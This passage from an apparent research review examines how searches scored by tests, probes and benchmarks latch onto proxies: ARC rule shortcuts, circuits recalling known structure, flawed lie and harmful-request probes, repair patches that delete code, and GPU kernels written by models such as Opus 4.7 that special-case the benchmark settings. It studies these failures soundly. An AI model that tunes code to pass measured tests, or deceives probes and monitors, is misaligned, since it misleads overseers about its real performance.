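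A high score on LSR-Synth therefore isn't enough to show that a language model supplied scientific insight. Yao and colleagues limit this conclusion to the benchmark, the lists and the search budgets they tested, and do not claim that language models are useless for finding equations.

### Rules for coloured grids

The study by Beger and colleagues uses puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 tests built around 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside, above and below, or same and different. In each puzzle, the solver infers a change from example grids. OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid on 77.1% of the tests when it received the grids as text. People, who saw the grids as pictures, did so on 73.0%.

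The solvers also stated their rules in words. Beger and colleagues graded a rule as *correct-intended* if it used the designers' intended idea, *correct-unintended* if it worked on all the examples through another pattern, and *incorrect* if it failed on the examples. They graded the three models in a setting where each could also run Python code, which left o3's accuracy almost unchanged at 75.6%. The table covers only the tests with a correct final grid.

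| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro thus relied on unintended or incorrect rules about as often as o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often. Excluding the rules that could not be classified raises the human share from about 7% to about 9%.

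In one puzzle, the task was to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping coloured shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the colour with the lowest density, which it calculated by dividing the colour's number of cells by the area of the smallest rectangle enclosing them. This rule works because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one. It was right on all the examples and would have been right on the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail if the top shape were a thin outline.

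The test grid, a single new input from the same puzzle, often fails to catch such a rule. Among o3's wrong grids, 52.1% came with a rule that fitted every example but was not the intended one. Together with the unintended rules behind its correct grids, these make about 137 such rules, of which the test grid exposed about 61, or 45%.

Beger and colleagues stress that unintended rules are not wrong. The examples fit many rules, and one is the target only because the designers judged it natural to people. A rule about the numerical codes for colours is a legitimate reading of a text grid, and nobody has tested whether people given the same text would use such rules too. The difference between intended and unintended rules still matters for the study, which was meant to check whether high accuracy shows humanlike abstraction.

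Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 was given the grids as images and could run code, it produced the right grid on 29.2% of the tests but the intended rule on 40.0%. Many of its mistakes came from misjudging the grid's size or an object's position.

The grades depend on human judgment, and pairs of independent graders agreed on about 85% of a sample. The models' stated rules matched their text grids in more than 92% of cases, which is good evidence, though not proof, that they used those rules. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 tests, the overall shares were stable, but the rule for a given test got the same grade all three times in only about 55% of cases. The study tested only models from 2025.

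### Circuits and remembered structure

*Discovery or Recall?*, an unsigned web page, describes searches that seemed to discover an answer but had recalled it. It is minor evidence because it reports few runs and names nobody who vouches for them, but its experiments separate the information given to a search from the information gained from its score.

The searches designed quantum circuits, which apply operations called gates to quantum bits, or qubits. A language model rewrote the list of gates, and a fixed program trained the circuit's adjustable angles and returned a score. In one task, the circuit had to classify tic-tac-toe positions, with one qubit for each of the nine cells. A gate could join any three qubits, which allows 84 combinations, eight of which are the game's winning lines. Earlier work had found that gates on those lines raise test accuracy by about 11 points.

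When the starter file listed the winning lines, all 916 three-qubit gates in the run lay on them. The experimenters then removed the list and every mention of the game, and secretly renumbered the qubits so that the lines no longer formed rows, columns or diagonals. In separate runs under these conditions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 put 35 of its 89 gates on winning lines, Sonnet 5 put 0 of 46, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put 7 of 95.

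Random choice would give 9.5%. A model that preferred well-connected qubits would reach 27.3%, because six of the lines happened to join qubits that the permitted two-qubit gates also linked. The other two lines had no such links, so a model could find them only by using the score. No model found either line, and none did in longer runs of 80 rounds in which the models were given no information about the data.

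GPT-5.6-sol recognised the game anyway and wrote that it was aligning its gates with the winning lines. Over five rounds it placed eight gates on the lines of an ordinary board, but only one of those lines was still a winning line after the renumbering. These circuits scored worse than its earlier ones, and it gave up the idea. Without the renumbering, it would have appeared to discover the winning lines through the search.

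In one of the longer runs, 12 of the model's 18 three-qubit gates (67%) lay on winning lines. However, a new circuit inherits its parent's gates, so the 12 gates amounted to only three separate choices. Seven of them lay on the same line, the only one shared by the ordinary and renumbered boards. When each combination of qubits is counted once, 3 out of 7 lie on winning lines, which is not significantly better than a preference for well-connected qubits would produce.

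A second task was to decide whether a network of eight points is connected. Each example recorded which of the 28 possible links were present. Renaming the points does not change the answer, so a good circuit can treat all eight qubits alike. In one version, the instructions and starter file stated that each of the 28 features coupled a pair of qubits. GPT-5.6-sol noticed that eight items form 28 pairs, inferred that the data described networks, and proposed a fully symmetric circuit in round 33. Its best circuit reached 96.0% test accuracy with 26 adjustable parameters. Without that information, the model reached 90.0% and never built a symmetric circuit, even with more rounds.

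The other two models never built one in either version, and their best circuits reached 92.0% when they had the information. Without it, the models found partial symmetries, such as one angle for all odd-numbered qubits and another for all even-numbered ones. This reduced the number of parameters, which the score also rewarded, but captured only a small part of the symmetry between the eight points.

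*Discovery or Recall?* attributes the whole difference to the sentence about pairs. That is plausible, since the model's own explanation started from the pairs, but the second version also left out the description of how the circuit read its inputs and produced its answer. Each model was run once per version, so chance could also account for part of the gap.

### The structure has to affect the score

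A third circuit task could not test whether the models would discover the intended structure, because the task could be solved without that structure. The inputs were quantum states of a ring of eight spins, and the experimenters hoped that the search would find a particular symmetric coupling between the spins. All three models reached 100% test accuracy within nine rounds without using this coupling. The experimenters then cut the training data to 24 examples and gave more weight to using few parameters. In Sonnet 5's run, the best circuit had no gates and still classified every test example correctly.

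The fixed parts of the program, which prepared the input and read out the result, already solved the task. The coupling could not raise the accuracy, so under a stronger penalty on size the best choice was to leave it out. The failure to find it therefore does not show whether the models can discover structure.

Researchers can check for this before a search begins by removing the intended structure from a known solution and measuring the loss. Peng and colleagues chose their twelve equations this way, keeping an equation only if deleting any one of its terms and refitting the rest left an NMSE above 10⁻³ on the training data. A formula that lacked one of the terms could therefore not match the score of the full law, though a formula that replaced the term with something else still might.

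## Searches for features inside language models

Engineers who monitor a language model would like to read concepts, such as whether it is lying, from its internal activity. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*. One way to find a concept in them is to train a *probe*, a small classifier, on activations from labelled texts. Another is to use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that reconstructs the activations from a few active units out of many thousands, and pick the unit that responds to the concept. Both methods keep whatever scores best on example texts, so both can return a correlate of the concept.

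The equations in the previous section had a known answer, but a search for a concept inside a language model does not. Even when a concept is easy to label, such as whether a word starts with S, nobody can look up which internal variable the model uses to represent it, or whether it has one. For a concept such as lying, people also disagree about the labels.

### Control tasks for probes

A flexible probe may learn to do a task by itself, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. In its main example, a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The matching *control task* assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy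 on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, a language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task. A selective probe may also follow a correlate. If every noun in a dataset came first in its sentence, a probe that read only word position would identify nouns easily but do poorly on the control task.

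Researchers can design a control for a correlate they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states recovered the answer more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the control by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking), so they had learned more than position.

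### Searching without labels

Nobody can label what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) therefore proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which uses no labels. It writes out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to turn the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The probe minimises

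(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when the probe is confident.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the minimum. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the probabilities is 0, so having an even number of letters scores as well as truth.

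The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can express every such property, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search and two standard clustering methods distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones well. The researchers then ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and the clustering methods sorted the prompts by the final word instead. Contrast-consistent search also sorted them perfectly by that word in many runs, depending on its random starting weights.

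In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion on whether the review was positive, again chosen at random, and all the methods learned Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. The original method subtracts the average difference between "yes" and "no" endings, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have trouble separating what a model knows from what a simulated character would believe, since both sets of beliefs can be consistent.

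### Feature absorption

The score that trains a sparse autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and penalises the amount of unit activity. It doesn't measure whether a unit matches a concept. People name the units afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is active.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a unit in Google's Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. The unit was active on most such words but inactive on "short", which the model could spell. A different unit, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. This second unit points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main unit, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of spelling information. Switching off this second unit sharply weakened the model's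 preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off had no significant effect.

This is called *feature absorption*, and the penalty on activity explains it. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the word "short" contains both. Two separate units need an activity of 1 each to reconstruct the word, or 2 in total. A single unit that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs it just as well with an activity of √2, about 1.41. Total activity is therefore lower when the main unit is inactive on "short", so that unit ends up computing "starts with S and is not 'short'".

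In an artificial test, an autoencoder was trained on 100 million examples. One feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a second, present in 5%, appeared only with the first. After training, the unit for the first feature was inactive whenever the second was present, which was a fifth of the cases in which it should have been active. As with the Lasso, more data of the same kind does not correct this error. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them.

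Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no autoencoder's best units matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. A larger autoencoder does not simply add the missing concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that it may learn narrower combinations of concepts because these reduce the number of active units. Gaps in what a unit detects are easy to miss. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a unit is active on 95% of the tokens starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5%.

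Researchers have no list of a real model's true features to compare an autoencoder's units with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from known features in *SynthSAEBench*. One type of autoencoder reconstructed these activations better by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

### AI agents that search for units

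*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well ten AI agents could search for units in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. In each of 20 tasks, an agent received a concept, such as text in Portuguese or reports of clinical symptoms, and had to choose one of 131,072 units at a given layer. The agent wrote its own test texts, up to 64 per request, and a program returned either the most active units or the activity of units the agent had specified. Each agent attempted every task three times.

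The evaluators scored the chosen unit on texts that the agents never saw. For Portuguese there were eight texts in the language and twelve controls, some of them deliberately confusing, such as English sentences about Portuguese. A unit's activity on a text is the average over its three most active tokens. The *activation* score measures selectivity as

100 × (2 × AUC − 1),

with negative values set to 0, so it is 100 if every text with the concept outranks every control. The *rank* score compares the unit's prominence with that of a unit chosen by experts. If r is the unit's average rank among all the units on texts with the concept, and rₑ is the expert unit's, the score is

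100 × 2rₑ / (r + rₑ),

which is 100 when they are equally prominent. For the *steering* score, the evaluators added the unit's direction to the model's activations as it wrote, and GPT-4o rated how strongly the output expressed the concept. The score is the gain over the unmodified model or a random direction, whichever did better, as a percentage of the rating scale.

| Chosen by | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
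|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

Most of the expert units were also checked on the evaluation texts, so the experts' activation score is not a fair held-out result, and their small lead on it means little. Their lead on steering is much larger, which suggests that many of the agents' units activate when a concept is present but do little to produce it.

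Some chosen units responded to narrow word cues. In the Portuguese task, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna submitted units that were inactive on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain but active on an English warranty statement. Claude Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in three languages and submitted its unit even though the unit was more active in English (4.50) than in Portuguese (3.81) or Spanish (1.19). None of these four units made the model write Portuguese in the steering examples.

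Opus 5 made better use of such evidence in the "cat" task. One candidate unit had an activity of 32.92 on sentences about cats, but also 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". Opus 5 concluded that the unit detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 submitted a unit that had an activity of 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed that activity as negligible in its report. The unit apparently responded to the format of clinical documents, since steering with it turned the model's self-introduction into a rambling patient history.

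A unit can score low on rank without being a proxy. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a unit that separated the 20 texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' unit. It scored only 3.97 on rank because its average position was 643rd, while the expert unit's was 13th.

### Probes for harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate a dataset of harmful requests from a dataset of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on further examples from the same sources, but between 0% and 43% accurate on two new harmful datasets. On the original sources, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

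To see what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in requests but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The training data evidently had few examples that contradicted a rule based on phrasing and vocabulary.

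### Probes for lies

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the target is a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant persona. The study tested eight published probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In the first test, false answers followed prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and true answers followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could tell the label from the prompt alone. In the second test, both true and false answers followed prompts like the flat-earther one. The third test separated truth from obedience. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's answer was either "(13)", which is true but disobedient, or "[11]", which is false but obedient.

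| Training data | AUC, different prompts | AUC, same persona prompt | AUC, truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest chat answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

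The probe with the largest training set almost always rated the false, obedient answer as more truthful than the true one. Only one older probe beat chance on this test, scoring 0.956, but it scored 0.196 on the first test.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so the true answer to those questions was the disobedient one. They designed this data to separate truth from obedience, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, and the results with personas are better evidence. Other correlates probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

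The activations may contain a better signal than the one a probe uses. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 directions, chosen with the help of labelled examples from each test dataset. The restricted probe still learned its weights from the role-play data alone, but its AUC on the two harder datasets rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The same directions were available to the original probe, but training put its weight on others. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, without any labels from the test datasets, the AUCs were 0.881 and 0.662.

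### Disagreement about the target

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on false statements that deceive nobody. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of examples of sarcasm, games of "wrong answers only" and actors reciting a line. They did better on translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines, flagging fewer than 36%. When the model played a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the statements and the other flagged 4%.

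Whether these are errors depends on the definition of a lie. Gupta and colleagues count the peasant's false statements as honest, because they reflect a character's limited knowledge and no intent to mislead. Von Klinski and colleagues count the false answers of a medieval physician persona as lies, because the default assistant can answer correctly. A probe that satisfied one definition would fail a test based on the other. There may also be no single internal feature to find. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues against a universal detector and reports that matching the probe to the type of deception raised the AUC on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697.

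The strongest positive results come from a narrower target and more varied data. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) looked only for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. It counts something as a belief if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model affirms it once a pressure to lie is removed, or the model had to learn it to do well in training. In many of the 163,016 training conversations, the model gives an honest or dishonest answer and is then asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Its reply may be honest or dishonest in either case, so a dishonest first answer does not reveal the label.

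These probes transferred to AI agents carrying out secret side tasks, with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one of them was telling the truth. A probe distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. The wording can't explain this result because it was the same for both models, but the probe might respond to some other trace of the training that gave one model the goal.

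Transfer is less convincing when the new data has the same format as the training data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly recognised lies about science and history, but *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template these lies shared. A probe can also have a high AUC and still miss most cases when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting false statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the cases when false alarms were limited to 1%.

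### Features as rewards

Goodhart's law may apply to internal features as well. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested this in simulation on Octo, a model that controls a robot. Some sparse autoencoder units were associated with success in a small pilot. A program then sampled several possible movements and chose the one that most activated such units. This raised the units' activity well above its level under random choice, but the robot completed the task in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choice. Octo on its own succeeded in all four, and the sampling method succeeded in three when it did not use the units' activity. Four episodes are very few, and a method that works half the time would succeed at most once in 31% of such tests.

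*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with probes. A grader with web search labelled factual claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B, and the researchers trained probes to predict the grader's verdicts. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims, and another rewarded the model for retracting or correcting them. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could not raise its reward by changing those activations. False claims fell by 58% when the system also chose the best of 32 corrections. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, 35 from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed, and 13 from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring, the original model's false claims fell by roughly 31%, so training with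 the probe reward accounts for only part of the gain.

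## Program searches scored by tests and benchmarks

Many program searches score each candidate by running it on a *test suite*, a set of inputs with their correct outputs, or on a benchmark that also measures speed or another property. The target is a program that works on every input, but the tests cover only some inputs, so a program can pass all of them and still fail on others.

### Patches that pass the tests

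*Automated program repair* searches for a patch, which is a change to faulty code. It starts from a test suite in which at least one test fails, generates altered versions of the program, and accepts a version that passes every test. Among early systems, GenProg was reported to have repaired 55 of 105 defects, RSRepair 24 of 24, and AE 54 of 105.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked these patches. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the right output on every input in the test suite, and *correct* if it removed the defect. The table counts the defects for which each system had at least one such patch. It includes Kali, a system the team built for comparison.

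| System | Reported as repaired | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Many of the reported repairs were not even plausible, because some test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only for exit code 0, the usual sign that a program finished without an error. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting some code or making a function or the whole program stop early. The test suites barely tested the features that these patches removed, and some patches opened new security holes. Kali, which can only delete or bypass code, did at least as well as the other three systems.

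Stronger tests eliminated GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and repeated the runs that had produced them, GenProg found no patches at all. One reason may be that correct patches were usually outside its search space. Another repair system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's contained them for only three of those 20. The score also gave little guidance. The faulty program typically failed just one test, so a nearly correct patch scored no higher than the original program.

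The same suites may be good enough for human programmers, who know what a feature is for and have other reasons not to delete it.

### Code tuned to the measured settings

Programs written by language models can fail outside the tests, even though the models know a good deal about what code is for. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied searches for fast *GPU kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics chip. The searches covered two suites, one of ten scientific tasks, such as simulating waves, and one of twelve cryptographic tasks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

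Each search began with a working kernel and ran for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model received the best kernel so far, along with measured speeds and any errors, and wrote one new version, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The score combined the kernel's speed in about three settings, such as three input sizes, and was zero if any output was wrong. After the last round, Gallego tested the final kernel in one further setting that the search had not used. The instructions required kernels to read such settings at run time and to work for any of them.

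Of 65 completed searches, 53 made the kernel at least 1.05 times as fast in the measured settings. In 37 of these 53, the kernel was also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast in the held-out setting, while in the other 16 it was incorrect or missed that speedup there.

| Reason | Wins | Example | Speed-up, measured settings | Speed-up, held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the measured settings, slow elsewhere | 9 | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
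| Wrong answers from code that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, table lookup | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Method suited only to the measured sizes or data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Hardware already at its limit | 2 | Opus 4.7, wave simulation | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The sumcheck kernel carries out one step of a cryptographic proof, multiplying entries from d tables of numbers. The value of d was 2 in every measured setting and 3 in the held-out setting, which also used a different number system for its arithmetic. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch with hand-optimised arithmetic for d = 2, and noted that this was the benchmark case. All other values of d went to a general routine, and improving that routine would not have raised the measured score. The instructions had forbidden fixing such values in advance, but the kernel technically complied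 because it read d while running and then branched on it.

GPT-5.5 produced a better kernel for this task, which was 10.1 times as fast in the measured settings and 4.28 times as fast in the held-out one. When Gallego repeated the Opus 4.7 search, the new kernel had no branch for d = 2, but it ran at 0.89 times the original speed in the held-out setting. This time the model had optimised multiplication only for the measured number system.

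Gallego calls this kind of tuning *fingerprinting*, and nobody had asked the models to do it. Sometimes reading the code would not have revealed it. On a task that multiplies long strings of bits, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to use a small table. The measured settings used the routine three times per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The held-out setting used it 15 times per thread, which exhausted the chip's fastest memory and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original.

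The table-lookup kernel contained a complete routine for a second number system, but one constant was off by 5 in about 9 billion. That routine did not run in any measured setting, so the error could not lower the score. GPT-5.5 used the right constant on the same task, and its kernel was 27.2 times as fast in the held-out setting.

These counts come from one type of chip and usually one search per combination of task and model. An AI model assigned the reasons for failure, and a second model, which did not see the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. The second model attributed two of the three failures in the third row to measurement noise, because those kernels were only 3% and 6% slower than the originals.

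### When the task description names the test

The descriptions of three cryptographic tasks accidentally named the held-out setting. In four searches, the final kernel had a special branch for that setting, which helped it pass the test. Without these, 33 of the 53 wins transferred.

To test the effect of disclosing the held-out setting, Gallego reran all three models on the three tasks, once with the original description and once with that setting removed. With the original descriptions, four of the nine kernels had a branch for the held-out setting. None of these four combinations of task and model produced one after the removal. GPT-5.5 did write one such branch without being told of the setting, on a task where the held-out value was a standard width in published cryptography. It also optimised the other widths, and the kernel was 20.8 times as fast in the held-out setting.

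Removing the information did not lower the overall pass rate, which was seven out of nine with it and eight out of nine without it. The largest reversal in the expected direction came from GPT-5.5 on an encryption routine. Its held-out speed-up fell from 2.31 to 0.68 once the description omitted the second modulus, which determines the arithmetic. Gallego attributes the fall to the missing information, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Even with an unchanged description, Opus 4.7's kernel for the same routine was 2.21 times as fast in the held-out setting in the first study and gave wrong answers in the repeat.

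### How far feedback can inflate a score

Each round of feedback carries information about the particular examples used for scoring. In the simplest loop, the feedback is one bit, which indicates whether the new program beat the old one. Each proposal depends on the earlier bits, so after k bits there are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs that the search could have tried. This limit can serve as the number of candidates in a bound like the earlier one for random examples, even though the search adapts to its scores.

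Suppose scores lie in a range of width B and the N scoring examples are a random sample. Gallego proves that, with probability at least 1 − β, no program's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

For ten rounds of one-bit feedback, three examples and a 5% risk, r is 1.33B, which is wider than the whole range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 examples. If each round instead returns three speeds as 64-bit numbers, k rises to 1,920 and the same r would take about 67,000 examples.

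A search can inflate its score at nearly this rate if programs can tell the examples apart. Suppose 48 examples are drawn from 12 equally likely types. By chance, some types will appear more often than others. The search groups the types into six pairs. For the first pair, it proposes a program that does better than a reference program on type 1 and worse by the same amount on type 2. If the new program scores higher, type 1 is the more common of the two. After one such comparison for each pair, the search can write a program that does better than the reference on the more common type in each pair and worse on the other.

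On new examples the gains and losses cancel, so this program is no better than the reference. On the original 48, however, it scored about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale in Gallego's simulation, where each gain or loss was 50 points. In general, with m types and gains of size σ, the expected inflation is at least

(σ/8)√(m/N).

The search uses k = m/2 comparisons, so the inflation grows as √(k/N), the same rate as in the upper bound.

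The upper bound holds for every search. It follows from a standard argument in research on analysts who test one hypothesis after another on the same holdout set. The reusable holdout was designed to solve that problem. The pairing strategy works only if programs can distinguish the examples, which kernels can do easily because the setting is one of their inputs.

The theorem describes a search designed to exploit the feedback. It doesn't predict how often an ordinary search will do so, and it doesn't explain most of the 16 failed transfers. The sumcheck kernel would stay fast on any number of new inputs like the measured ones. Its weakness appeared only when d changed, because none of the measured settings revealed it.

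Benchmark designers can make fingerprinting harder by drawing the held-out setting from a large range. If a program can name at most L settings and none of them has a probability above μ, the expected inflation is at most 2σL√(μ/N). Encryption standards use only a handful of moduli, so a model can write a branch for each, but it can't do that for 100,000 possible input sizes. This bound does not cover a program that branches on a whole range of sizes. In the scientific suite, the models had prepared for input sizes that are powers of two, and two tuned kernels failed only because the held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, are not powers of two.

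### Searches that overfitted less than the bound allows

Selecting a winner on a small set of examples doesn't always do much harm. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes a search that assembled programs from ten kinds of building blocks, some of which use small language models, and scored about 14,400 candidates. The program selected on 60 coding and tool-use examples scored 82.3% on those and 77.6% on 73 new ones. The new set was harder, and the programs the search kept lost 7 to 8 points on average, so the winner's loss of 4.7 points isn't evidence of overfitting. Even if all 14,400 candidates had been fixed in advance, a bound of the same kind would have allowed an inflation of about 32 points at a 5% risk.

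This is one program from one search. Two candidates with scores too close to separate still differed on 17 of the 60 examples. In one run, the leading program's accuracy leveled off after ten examples, but the program that was best on all 109 did not join the leaders until the hundredth, so a flat accuracy curve is poor evidence that a search has found its best program.

In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs that use a model's internal numbers to estimate whether a factual claim is wrong. The search scored candidates on one dataset, PopQA. On nine test sets, eight of them from other datasets, the best programs beat the strongest existing method on six and tied with it on one. Programs written by Claude models used 10 to 30 features, although the instructions allowed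 only three, and generalised better than the simpler programs.

On other tasks, including translation, summarisation and mathematics, many of the same programs did worse than the simple method the search had started from. New programs evolved on examples of the new task matched existing methods.

People have also reused public test sets for years with less overfitting than the theory allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect new test photographs for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the models that did better on the old ones generally did better on the new ones too. This suggests that the new photographs were harder, since models fitted to the old test set would have fallen in the ranking.

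In MLE-bench, a benchmark on which AI agents build machine-learning models and can win medals, the agents submit the solution with the best validation score. According to an analysis cited in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had submitted the solution with the best test score. This gap overstates the harm from overfitting, because picking the best of many noisy test results would raise the medal rate even if the validation scores were unbiased.

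### Refining the starting program

Scores can also send a search in the wrong direction. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token in a memory called the key-value cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that decide which tokens to discard when memory is short. They scored the programs with RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can find information in a long text.

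One early program scored 85.5 when it had to discard 12% of the cache, the setting used in that search. When it had to discard 83%, it scored about 40 points below existing methods. The researchers then moved the search to the 83% setting, reviewed 17 possible signals of a token's importance, and wrote a new starting program that used three of them. This program scored about 91.2 before the search began. The search then adjusted the program's three weights, which raised the score by about 0.2.

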